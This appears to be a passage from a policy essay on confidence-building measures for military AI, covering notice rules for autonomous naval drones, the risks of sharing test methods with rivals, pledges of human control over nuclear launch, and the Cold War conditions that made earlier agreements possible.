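2. It gives notice 42 days ahead, with the number and type of boats, their visible weapons, the area and the dates.
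3. It may send more than 100 boats only if it listed the deployment on a calendar by 15 November of the previous year.
4. If it sends boats out at short notice, it tells the others when they leave port.
5. Other states may send observers when 30 or more boats take part.

The original Stockholm rules would not have covered most such deployments, because they applied to activity at sea only when it was part of a notifiable activity in Europe, such as a land exercise supported by warships.

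Much of this rule is workable. Observers can count surface boats from aircraft or satellite images, and a neighbour can see when the boats arrive and whether they stay in the area. Small boats would be harder to count in bad weather, and underwater craft would be much harder. A navy could also avoid giving notice by sending three groups of 19 unarmed boats under separate commands. The Stockholm agreement had a similar loophole, but dividing an army exercise into small independent parts spoils much of the training. Dividing the boats would be less of a drawback, because software can coordinate three groups almost as easily as one.

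Inspections would also come too late. Troops on an exercise can't go far in the 36 hours that the Stockholm agreement allowed before inspectors arrived, but a boat travelling at 20 knots covers 720 nautical miles in that time.

A more basic problem is that the number of boats is a poor measure of the danger. The Stockholm negotiators feared a surprise invasion, which takes many troops and tanks, so it made sense to count them. With autonomous boats, the fear is that one will do something nobody intended. A software fault in a single boat can cause that, even if 19 others work properly.

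A notice giving the boats' number, dates and patrol area would remain accurate even if their software changed. If the navy gave notice six weeks before the boats sailed and updated their software every week, they would receive six updates in between, any of which might change how they respond to a warning shot.

The rule could require notice of every update, but most updates would be trivial, and a 42-day wait would keep the navy from fixing dangerous faults quickly. It could instead require notice only of updates that change behaviour. The navy would then have to know which ones do, and with machine learning a small change in training can have effects that its engineers miss. Or the rule could freeze the software for the length of the deployment, except for urgent repairs. This would keep the boats' behaviour more stable, but other countries could not see whether the navy was keeping its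 word.

As a technical fix, the navy could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in its notice. This short code changes if anyone alters the software, but doesn't reveal the software. It proves something only if an inspector can check that the computer aboard is running that version. Even Stockholm, which had the most intrusive checks of these five regimes, kept inspectors out of naval vessels.

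The most practical form of advance notice would probably cover the boats' conduct but not their code. The navy would announce how close its boats will come to other ships, how fast they will go and what they will do when hailed, and it would announce any change before it took effect. Other ships would notice if an update changed how the boats behaved in routine encounters, but the boats' response to an attack would stay hidden, as with the promise to shoot second.

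### Helping a rival test its weapons

The T&E measures could give a rival better weapons by teaching it to test its AI properly. The older notices did not carry this risk, because telling the Soviet Union about a missile launch did not improve Soviet missiles. In their CSET article, Imbrie and Kania weighed the risk against the accidents and miscalculations that cooperation could prevent. Horowitz and Scharre described a choice between a rival with unsafe AI and a rival with effective AI, and left it open.

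Whether sharing test methods is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a war is. Suppose sharing would prevent 2 units of accident harm a year but add 100 units of harm if a war broke out. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 2% a year. An accident could itself start a war, which strengthens the case for sharing.

Better testing might not reduce the number of accidents, because a military that trusts a system more could well use it more. If testing halves a rival's accident rate from two per 1,000 patrols to one, but the rival then sends its boats on 3,000 patrols a year instead of 1,000, yearly accidents rise from two to three.

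Imbrie and Kania cited the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for sharing. Accounts differ on what the United States gave the Soviet Union. Imbrie and Kania write that it "developed and offered to share" the locks. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared "basic designs" in the early 1960s, and that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose research they cite, describes the help as general concepts. None of these accounts describes the United States handing over working locks, so the precedent mostly supports sharing ideas. The Clinton administration refused China's request for help with such locks in the 1990s because it thought the details would reveal too much about the design of American weapons.

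A second weakness of the comparison with AI is that testing is much harder to separate from a weapon's performance than locks are. A lock mainly stops people from using a bomb without permission and does not make the bomb more accurate or powerful. The United States therefore lost little if Soviet locks improved, though a government that trusts its locks may be more willing to station weapons near a border. By contrast, when trials show that a drone mistook a fishing boat for a warship, its engineers also learn how to make it better at finding warships.

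Imbrie and Kania's suggestions resemble the lock more than general help with testing does. They proposed that American, Chinese and Russian experts explore failsafe mechanisms, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong, and algorithms that supervise other algorithms. They also wanted the governments to agree in advance which types of research they were willing to share. A method for stopping a boat that loses contact would be a good candidate, because it would prevent accidents but do little to help the boat fight.

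Bucknall and colleagues examined this question more systematically, for AI safety research in general. They asked of each research area whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, and protocols are written versions of practices that both sides already know. They judged cooperation harder on shared infrastructure, because computing clusters can serve almost any purpose, and on methods for evaluating models, because techniques for finding out the most a model can do may also help a rival get more out of its own models.

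By this classification, common T&E standards would be among the easier subjects as long as they set down what both militaries already do. Exchanging actual test methods would move the two sides into the harder area of evaluation. This suggests that the safest agreements on testing would also teach a careless military the least. Verification is the more promising of the two easier areas for military AI, because a reliable way to confirm which software a boat is running would solve much of the problem with the notification rule above. Most verification methods are still immature, though, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that developing them could expose sensitive information. Their ratings are reasoned judgements about research in general, and they did not test them on cases of military cooperation.

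Politics can end cooperation that is technically safe. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed the two governments' official work on nuclear security. Their experts still met at the centre in July 2026. Few interests shared by rivals are clearer than keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, so cooperation on safety research for military AI would probably be at least as vulnerable.

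### The tools for general-purpose models

The proposals up to 2022 were mostly about weapons and the systems that support them. In 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society took part. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the proceedings that August.

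Several of the workshop's measures closely resemble older ones. Besides crisis hotlines, participants proposed sharing information about incidents, much as the 1971 agreement did for nuclear accidents. They also proposed system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safety measures. System cards are similar to publishing T&E, but they can include results for a particular model, which Horowitz and Scharre did not ask militaries to reveal. Developers could also share datasets and evaluations, and test each other's models for weaknesses in joint exercises. The proposal to mark AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin resembles the one to mark autonomous vehicles.

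The main change was that the workshop expected either companies or governments to carry out the measures, because companies build most foundation models, while governments own missiles and warships. A company can publish a system card without waiting for a treaty, as OpenAI had already done for GPT-4 that March. The participants also aimed to address a wider range of harms, including human rights abuses and the spread of unconventional weapons as well as accidental escalation.

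Shoker and colleagues were more optimistic about the sharing dilemma than Imbrie and Kania. They argued that performance and safety are separate lines of research, so companies can share one without revealing the other. For example, they distinguished a model's ability to explain nuclear physics from its refusal to give details about building a bomb. The distinction holds for some safeguards, but Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as a counterexample. This method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also improves their performance.

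Advance notice would be even harder for these models than for boats. Shoker and colleagues point out that developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training, so a company could announce a release date six weeks ahead without knowing all of the model's capabilities. A military customer may then modify the model for its own use. The company's system card would not cover those changes, and the military would have to decide whether to publish its own tests.

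## Pledges of human control over nuclear launch

The last two of the thirteen options in Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report would limit the use of AI in nuclear forces. Under the first, the nuclear powers would agree that a person must make every decision to launch. This would rule out any automatic trigger, including a "dead hand" system that retaliates by itself after an attack has killed a country's leaders. Under the second, they would keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed bombers, uncrewed submarines and other uncrewed platforms that return from their missions. Missiles and bombs would still be allowed, because people control the platforms that launch them.

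The second measure requires a crew aboard. Horowitz and Scharre want this because a crew can physically stop a launch if the software fails or someone hacks the radio link. A remotely piloted bomber whose operator on the ground decides when to fire would satisfy the first measure but violate the second.

Some American officers already leaned towards human control. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he liked "the man in the loop" for the new B-21 bomber. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, called nuclear command and control the "one area where I pause" about using AI. Horowitz and Scharre note that such views may reflect bureaucratic interests as well as concern for stability. Either way, a state that wants human control for its own reasons can promise it without first checking that its rivals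 do the same.

### The commission's case for a promise nobody can check

In November 2020, arms control experts met representatives of the National Security Commission on AI and pressed for human control of all nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association. Four months later, the commission's first recommendation on autonomous weapons was that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The commission wanted the statement included in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review and wanted Washington to press Russia, China and the other nuclear powers to make similar ones. The statement would not change US practice, since a Pentagon handbook already said that using nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President".

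The commission conceded that nobody could verify such promises. It argued that they could still be stabilizing, because a country confident that others aren't building risky automatic systems has less reason to build one itself. An American statement could also calm fears of an AI-directed surprise attack.

The commission wrongly called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does. Its argument holds only if each side is content to keep the deal as long as it expects the other to, as the two navies were with their rule. That fairly describes governments that would automate only to keep up with a rival's machines, but not a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, because missiles launched on a human order would kill them just as surely.

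### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

A decapitation strike kills or isolates a country's leaders. A government that fears one may want automatic retaliation to protect its second-strike capability, the ability to hit back with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Horowitz and Scharre take this argument seriously. Automatic retaliation could deter an attacker. It could also make a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain can wait for better information. Without it, they might feel they had to launch on an ambiguous warning or lose the chance to retaliate. A ban on automatic retaliation systems, known as dead hands, could therefore make a state that fears decapitation more likely to launch first.

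The main precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that Moscow "actually deployed" it. In his own 2026 article on strategic stability, Horowitz also describes it as deployed during the Cold War, but adds that accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The evidence he cites includes interviews with Soviet insiders from 1990 and 1993. In most accounts, it worked roughly like this:

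1. The system detected signs of a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.
2. It notified the General Staff and waited for a response.
3. If none came, it passed the authority to launch to officers lower down.
4. Rockets carrying radio transmitters sent out the launch order.

On this description the third step was automatic, but a person may still have made the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz write that launch authority went to a lower-level official who operated the system. If that official could refuse, Perimeter arguably kept a human in charge of the launch, and a government could run something similar today without breaking a loosely worded pledge. The United States automated a later step, in which its emergency message system carried the launch order to commanders in the field once a person had activated it. To rule out Perimeter, a pledge would have to require that a human decide,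 and also specify who that may be and how they get the authority.

Besides fearing decapitation, a state might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz ran a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the British public, in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. This result is in tension with the 2021 report, which expressed doubt that anyone would believe a leader who claimed to have handed a war to a machine. But the experiment told respondents that the threat was automated, whereas a real government would have to convince its opponents, which would be very hard to do safely.

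Two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand. Shanahan rejected the proposal in 2019, saying, "No. We do not."

### Poseidon and the ban on uncrewed platforms

In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, then in development, that would carry "massive nuclear ordnance". Russia calls it Poseidon, formerly Status-6, and in theory it could wait near the American coast for years. Horowitz reports disagreement over whether the system exists and how close it is to deployment. Putin's speech shows that Russia wanted such a weapon, or wanted others to think so, but not that it can field one. Russian officers have also raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

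The 2021 report's proposed ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms might not cover Poseidon, the obvious target. Horowitz and Scharre exempt weapons that make a one-way trip, including torpedoes, and Horowitz now calls Poseidon more a torpedo than a platform. Yet a drone that waits off a foreign coast for years has nobody aboard for all that time, which is what the ban was meant to prevent. Limiting how long any uncrewed vehicle may carry a nuclear weapon, perhaps to a day, could close this gap by ruling out waiting drones while still allowing missiles.

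Such a rule would be hard to check at sea, and some states would have reasons to refuse it. An uncrewed bomber that refuels in the air could fly for weeks. For a country with few nuclear weapons, platforms that rarely return to base might be the most likely to survive a first strike. Horowitz thinks most countries will still avoid them because leaders want firm control over anything that can launch a nuclear weapon, though he admits that Russia is a large exception.

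### Who is most likely to automate

Horowitz mainly argues in a 2026 article that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A confident state gains little from a faster or more automatic system but still risks the system failing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government puts the yearly chance of a disarming attack at 0.5% and thinks automatic retaliation would cut it to 0.1%. If it considers an accidental launch as disastrous as an attack, it should accept a machine with up to a 0.4% chance of firing by mistake each year. A government with well-hidden submarines might put the chance of such an attack at only 0.02%. For that government, even a machine that deterred every attack would be worth having only if it fired by mistake less than once in 5,000 years.

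Horowitz sees the pattern in American officials' reluctance to automate and in Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers, which he links to its weaker conventional forces. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate, but acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and still worried about losing its leadership, so Perimeter suggests that confidence also depends on whether the people who give the orders would survive.

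In his account, the type of government also matters. An autocrat may fear that officers would disobey a launch order, and software would reduce the number of people needed to carry it out. But an autocrat who distrusts officers may not want to give up control to software either. The commission had conceded in a footnote that a political agreement was unlikely to help where leaders trust machines more than people.

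If Horowitz is right, a pledge will appeal most to the states that are least likely to automate launch anyway. The others would need reassurance that their weapons and leaders could survive an attack, and AI may make that harder to give. Drones and software that track mobile missile launchers or submarines could undermine a rival's confidence even if nobody automated a launch. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. A launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour can be about 17 kilometres away twenty minutes after a drone spots it, and the physics of underwater communication makes submarines hard to follow. However, a nervous government might automate launch because it expects tracking to improve.

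### What cheating would cost

Horowitz and Scharre argue that a country that pledges human control over nuclear launch would lose little if another signatory cheated. Under a treaty that limits missiles, a country that complies while its rival secretly builds more ends up weaker. A country that pledges human control usually gives up nothing it wanted, because most states would sign only if humans already made their launch decisions. A rival's secret automated launch system, or "dead hand", would be just as dangerous without an agreement.

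Secrecy also defeats much of the purpose of a dead hand, because the system can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. A government that wants it as a deterrent therefore has to reveal that it broke its pledge, but one that only wants its own leaders to feel able to wait out a false alarm could keep the system hidden.

A pledge that requires so little of the states making it may change very little. It would be useful mostly in the future, if officials could cite it against a later proposal for an American dead hand, or if it led newer nuclear powers to explain how they make launch decisions. Horowitz and Scharre mention the second benefit, which may be the larger one because outsiders know less about those countries' procedures.

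### What governments promised

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control over the actions behind any decision to use nuclear weapons, which they described as long-standing policy. They made the promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That October, the Department of Defense made a nearly identical commitment for the United States alone in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, as the commission had asked. The department also said that American forces could withstand a first attack and did not rely on launching while one was under way. This fits Horowitz's argument, although one country confident in its forces is weak evidence for it.

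China joined these pledges on November 16, 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The sentence on nuclear weapons is almost the same in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Only the American account says that both leaders also stressed the need for prudence in developing military AI.

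| Text | Exact words | Information leaders receive | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, March 2021 | Decisions to authorize use "must only be made by humans" | Left open; a footnote supports AI in early warning | Recommendation |
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Included | Joint political promise |
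| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Included | National policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Left open | Matching sentences in two separate accounts |

The 2022 promises are much broader than the one from Lima because the word "informing" extends them to the warnings and analysis that reach a leader before any decision. The American review also covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which could matter if a machine kept a war going after leaders had agreed to end it. The Lima sentence is also weaker, since the two presidents affirmed a need, while the three Western governments wrote "we will". None of these commitments mentions uncrewed platforms, so a remotely piloted nuclear bomber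 would be compatible with all of them as long as a person gave the order to fire.

China's agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is the most important step so far, because Beijing had no alliance with Washington to encourage it. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035. A growing arsenal could make a country more comfortable with such a pledge, but it is equally possible that China never planned to automate launch decisions and gave up nothing.

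Russia is the main country missing from these pledges. In January 2022 it joined the other four in affirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and the three Western governments used their July paper to condemn its nuclear rhetoric. Horowitz lists France, China, Britain and the United States as countries that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, but not Russia. Its absence from the list does not amount to a refusal, but Perimeter and Poseidon are both Russian systems.

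Progress since Lima has been slow. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (September 2026), Shanahan called the Biden–Xi statement an important starting point and hoped that Xi's coming summit with Donald Trump would turn it into concrete measures. After the two leaders met in November, officials spoke of human control over AI and military decisions in more general terms. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published that month by Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs, reported that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but had not made formal commitments to renounce them. "Formal" here probably means binding, since the 2022 promises are explicit.

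Perry World House nevertheless considers AI one of the more promising subjects for nuclear cooperation, because other routes have closed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and the NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed document. Part of the reason for the optimism is that states give up little by making the pledge. Agreeing on how AI may be used before the launch decision would be harder.

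### Early warning and advice to leaders

The best-known case for human judgment in early warning dates from 1983, when the Soviet warning system Oko signaled an incoming American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged it to be a malfunction and reported it as one. A pledge limited to the launch decision would require a leader to make the final choice, but it would not require keeping an officer in Petrov's position.

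Keeping an officer in the launch process would not be enough if he trusted the machine too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those participants did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and fully reliable indicators. The participants were not missile officers, whose training may protect them to some extent, but the same tendency could easily appear in a warning centre.

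Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every five years. If the officers on duty report one in 100 of these as real, a false warning reaches the country's leaders about once every 500 years. If the officers have learned to trust the software and report half of them, that happens about once every ten years, even though a human is still in the loop.

AI could still have a role in early warning. The commission wanted it to help combine data from several sensors and filter out false detections, and Horowitz points out that recognizing a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. It is harder to decide how much of the assessment should be left to software before a person looks at it.

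The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This doesn't necessarily break the 2022 promise, which requires human involvement in informing the president but does not forbid AI. Neither that promise nor the joint one specifies how much a person has to check.

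Shanahan has come to worry more about AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions than about machines with launch authority. He thinks the most consequential risks may come from the former. With such AI, a president could make every nuclear decision personally and still be choosing from options that software had selected, based on a summary that software had written.

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, similarly considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and have held no sustained talks on how each would apply it. He proposes a formal commitment from the major nuclear powers and technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. The experts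 who met the commission in 2020 had suggested much the same under the name "tripwires". Such a block could stop a machine from acting without approval, but it would not stop a person from approving an attack because of a false warning.

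## The Cold War conditions behind the measures

The superpowers agreed on their CBMs in circumstances that may not return, as some proponents of AI versions said early on. In their 2020 Orbis article, Horowitz and colleagues examined the conditions that led to the first CBMs and concluded that similar measures were unlikely to succeed today unless states adapted them. They hoped that dialogue could help states learn the implicit rules around a new weapon, such as which acts call for retaliation, before they had combat experience with it.

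The superpowers did learn at least one such rule without fighting. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, but the two sides came to tolerate each other's spy satellites, and in the SALT I accords of 1972 they promised not to interfere with them.

Militaries had little combat experience with autonomous systems when the article appeared. Some have since gained a great deal of experience with drones in the war in Ukraine, including drones that steer themselves to a target after losing their radio link. But because Russia and Ukraine were already at war, their experience is a poor guide to how Washington would interpret an unexplained shot from a Chinese drone in peacetime, which is the sort of question CBMs would have to settle.

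Fisher's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998) described in detail what had made the European measures possible. Governments were then considering CBMs for South Asia, the Middle East and Korea, and Fisher pointed out that nobody had established which conditions were essential and which merely helped. The table compares seven possible conditions with the situation of the United States and its two main rivals.

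| Condition | Cold War measure that depended on it most | Between Washington and its rivals, 2019–2022 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared fright | Hotline, 1963 | Absent for AI | Absent for military AI |
| A shared interest in avoiding nuclear war | Hotline; accidents agreement, 1971 | Present | Present |
| Rough parity | Stockholm rules, 1986 | Nuclear parity with Russia, but not with China | The same, though China's arsenal is growing |
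| Two main parties | Hotline; INCSEA, 1972 | Partly: any two powers can make a deal, but many others build drones | The same, with more builders |
| Accepted borders | Helsinki rules, 1975 | Absent | Absent |
| Countable and visible weapons | Stockholm rules; launch notices, 1988 | Present for most vehicles, absent for software | The same |
| Regular military contact | INCSEA | Fragile with China; mostly lost with Russia in 2022 | Restored but fragile with China; weak with Russia |

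### Fear of an accident

The clearest case is the hotline, which followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, notes that in 1963 the superpowers also agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. He thinks the crisis encouraged new approaches by making both sides face how close they had come to nuclear war. Fisher says only that the crisis "perhaps" provided the necessary impetus.

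Later measures depended less on a single scare. The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) followed years of minor collisions. The worst scare of the 1980s was probably the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983. Some Soviet officials may have taken it for preparations for an attack, though historians disagree about how worried Moscow was. The Stockholm talks began two months later, but the exercise didn't prompt them, because governments had already agreed in September to hold them.

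A scare does most to encourage confidence-building measures when both sides feel it and both attribute it to the risk of accident. According to *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024), Chinese experts have traditionally considered inadvertent escalation a negligible danger. One Chinese scholar, Wu Riqiang, analysed whether a conventional war with the United States could turn nuclear by accident and judged the risks "extremely low". The Pentagon believes that Chinese strategists expect modern sensors and networks to let leaders control how a conflict develops. This is a rival's interpretation, but if it is even roughly right, American proposals for preventing AI accidents address a problem that many Chinese officers don't think they have.

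Some of them have also suspected a trick. Witherspoon and colleagues report that China used to describe American talk of crisis management as a cover for aggressive military actions. They see signs of change in a crisis communications working group that the two militaries first convened in October 2020. China's military feared an American surprise attack that year, but the United States was not planning one and so did not share the fear.

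Russia presents a different problem. Its nuclear threats over Ukraine in 2022 frightened Western governments, but Moscow intended that effect and so had little reason to reassure them.

Russia, China and the United States presumably all still want to avoid a nuclear war. CNAS describes a narrow Cold War version of this shared interest, in which both superpowers accepted that war might come but wanted it to start only through a deliberate decision. In Europe this interest covered almost everything their armies did, since any fight there might have become nuclear. An accident with a robot boat near a reef is much less likely to lead to a nuclear exchange, so the same interest gives governments a weaker reason to agree on rules for such boats.

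Fisher borrows the idea of "ripeness" from the study of negotiations. Richard Haass, one of her sources, listed four requirements. Both sides have to prefer an agreement to having none, their leaders have to be able to make one, the compromise has to be acceptable at home, and both sides have to accept the process. The first is hard to meet for military AI without a serious accident. The proposers sensibly wanted rules before an accident happened, but this meant asking governments to act without the motive that produced the hotline.

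### Parity and the number of parties

Fisher describes Cold War Europe as two roughly symmetrical blocs, each dominated by a superpower, and thinks this balance may have made CBMs easier to negotiate and carry out. Not all of them required this balance, since the United States had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when the two countries set up the hotline in 1963. The US stockpile today, about 3,700 warheads, is about six times China's roughly 600.

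Parity matters more for measures that require states to reveal information. In 1997 two Chinese authors, Liu Huaqiu and Zheng Hua, argued that openness helps a strong country by advertising its strength and hurts a weak one by exposing its vulnerabilities. Emma Ashford replied to this worry in the Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021). She agreed that China, as the weaker power, had feared revealing its weaknesses, but argued that its growing strength gave it less to fear.

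Experience so far does not support her prediction. In 2003 the Chinese scholar Li Bin similarly predicted that China would become more open about its nuclear forces as they became better able to survive an attack. Witherspoon and colleagues report that this has not happened. They link China's secrecy partly to a military tradition that values keeping opponents uncertain, and greater strength would not necessarily change that.

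AI may also make it harder for governments to compare their military strength. CNAS expected this to happen as more of a military's capability came to lie in software, though better intelligence tools could have the opposite effect. A government that doesn't know whether it is ahead may worry that openness will expose its weakness or give away its lead.

The number of parties mattered mainly for practical reasons. Two capitals need only one hotline, but linking every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states would take 36. Yet 35 states signed the Helsinki rules of 1975. Darilek writes that neither superpower genuinely welcomed the Helsinki CBMs. Some of the smaller neutral and non-aligned states pushed hardest for them because they resented being excluded from the Vienna talks between the two alliances on troop numbers.

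Other parties could help with AI in the same way, for instance if countries around the South China Sea pressed both powers to agree on rules for drones. CNAS is not very hopeful about the region's main security forum, whose members can act only by consensus and so struggle to turn dialogue into policy on contested issues. Ashford preferred bilateral agreements in Asia and broader ones in Europe. A bilateral agreement would cover the encounters that most worried the proposers, but not drones belonging to anyone else.

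### Accepted borders

European governments had largely stopped arguing over borders before they negotiated the Helsinki rules. West Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that renounced force, and in 1971 the four occupying powers reached an agreement on Berlin. Fisher considers this settlement critically important.

It also gave the two sides something to trade. As *Trust and Transparency at the CSCE, 1969–1975* recounts, the Warsaw Pact states mainly wanted the conference to confirm their sovereignty and the postwar borders, while the NATO states wanted openness, freer movement, human rights and CBMs. The Final Act gave each side some of what it wanted. The earlier measures needed no such bargain. The superpowers set up the hotline less than two years after the Berlin Wall went up, and INCSEA covered the high seas, which no state owns.

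An American president could hardly offer China a similar trade, because China wants the United States to accept its position on Taiwan and to reduce surveillance near its coast. Witherspoon and colleagues cite the retired Chinese officer Zhou Bo on how this affected the two countries' maritime safety talks. The Americans complained about particular encounters, while the Chinese argued for reducing or ending surveillance. Rules for safer encounters favour the side that wants the encounters to continue. If the risk of a collision discourages some American patrols, China gives up a small advantage by making encounters safer.

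The invasion of Ukraine ended any shared view of borders between Russia and the West. Fisher's evidence from other regions suggests that this doesn't rule out modest CBMs, since India and Pakistan carried them out without accepting each other's territorial claims, as did countries in the Middle East. Settled borders may be necessary for a regime as broad as Helsinki's, but not for a hotline or a few rules about drones.

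### What the other side can see, and whom it can ask

*Crisis in arms control*, a 2022 overview, describes cyber and AI as "invisible" capabilities that could threaten nuclear stability. This is only partly true of military AI, because a drone is visible even though its software isn't. INCSEA relied on visible conduct, and the Stockholm rules and the launch notices relied on things the other side could count or detect.

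Even tanks and troops were less transparent than the rules intended. The political scientist Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, mentions complaints in 1989 that Soviet units took part in exercises under special names, so observers couldn't easily tell which regiments they were watching. He also argues that the rules were too inflexible to keep up with changes in military technology. Software can be updated in an afternoon, much faster than those changes, which usually took years.

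Militaries had little regular contact with each other before 2022. Ashford reports that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on four high-level dialogues in 2017, that only one met the following year, and that all four had effectively ended by 2019. According to Lawfare, when Biden and Xi met in November 2023, they reopened the military talks that China had cancelled the year before and agreed to start a dialogue on AI.

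Regular contact between American and Soviet officers was as much a result of the old measures as a condition for them. Naval officers from the two countries met every year because INCSEA required it. The lack of regular meetings is therefore a weak argument against an agreement on autonomous incidents, since the agreement could establish such meetings. It is a better argument against measures that need officers who already know each other.

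Another condition Fisher names is that relatively few people cared about CBMs. Public attention, especially in the United States, was on the nuclear missile talks, so the diplomats working on exercises and observers may have had more room to compromise. When the missile talks collapsed in late 1983, the CBM talks were the only East–West arms control forum still operating, and Western European leaders under pressure from large peace movements wanted them to continue. By contrast, leaders describe AI as decisive for national power, and any concession on it is likely to attract attention. An agreement on a subject that draws less attention, such as radio frequencies for drones, might have a better chance than one presented as an agreement on AI.

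### Whether trust has to come first

A Chinese scholar of language told Witherspoon and colleagues that confidence-building measures result from trust and cannot be its starting point. On this view, a signature is worthless unless you already trust the signer. He compared Western banks, which lend against a borrower's assets and rely on the courts if the borrower doesn't pay, with the private banks of Ming-dynasty China. Those banks operated on the edge of the law and lent to people with a good reputation, because no court could force a powerful debtor to repay.

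Another scholar they interviewed traced part of the disagreement to translation. The Chinese term for CBMs uses a word closer to "trust" than to "confidence". Trust here means believing that the other side doesn't want to harm you, which two countries that aim nuclear weapons at each other can hardly do. Confidence, as Western strategists use the word, requires only being able to check what the other side has and is doing. Witherspoon and colleagues stress that Chinese experts do not all agree. Officials may also find the cultural explanation convenient.

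The opposing view is that friendly states don't need CBMs. Fisher quotes the Israeli scholars Ariel Levite and Emily Landau, who found that CBMs had always emerged amid profound distrust. *Trust and Transparency at the CSCE* makes a similar point about Helsinki, where governments concluded a major agreement without trust. Ashford calls CBMs the perfect tool when states are unsure of each other's intentions, because they hedge against the other side turning out to be aggressive. However, GCSP's *Costly Signals*, on possible steps between Russia and Ukraine, describes CBMs as working through reciprocity, with one side taking a step on the understanding that the other will respond. The side that moves first therefore needs at least a little trust in the other.

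How much trust a measure needs depends on what a state would lose if the other side cheated. Say that a state gains b if both sides comply and loses c if only it complies. If p is its estimate of the chance that the other side will comply, joining is worthwhile when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c/(b + c)

For a hotline, the gain might be 9 and the loss only 1, since a government that gets no answer has lost little more than the equipment. It should join if it sees more than a 10% chance that the other side will use the line properly. For an exchange of test results on a weapon, the gain might be 3 and the loss 9, because a rival that lied about its own results would still learn where the weapon fails. The required chance rises to 75%. Judging by these illustrative numbers, each view seems right about a different measure. Rivals can start with a hotline, but they probably need some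 trust before they exchange test data.

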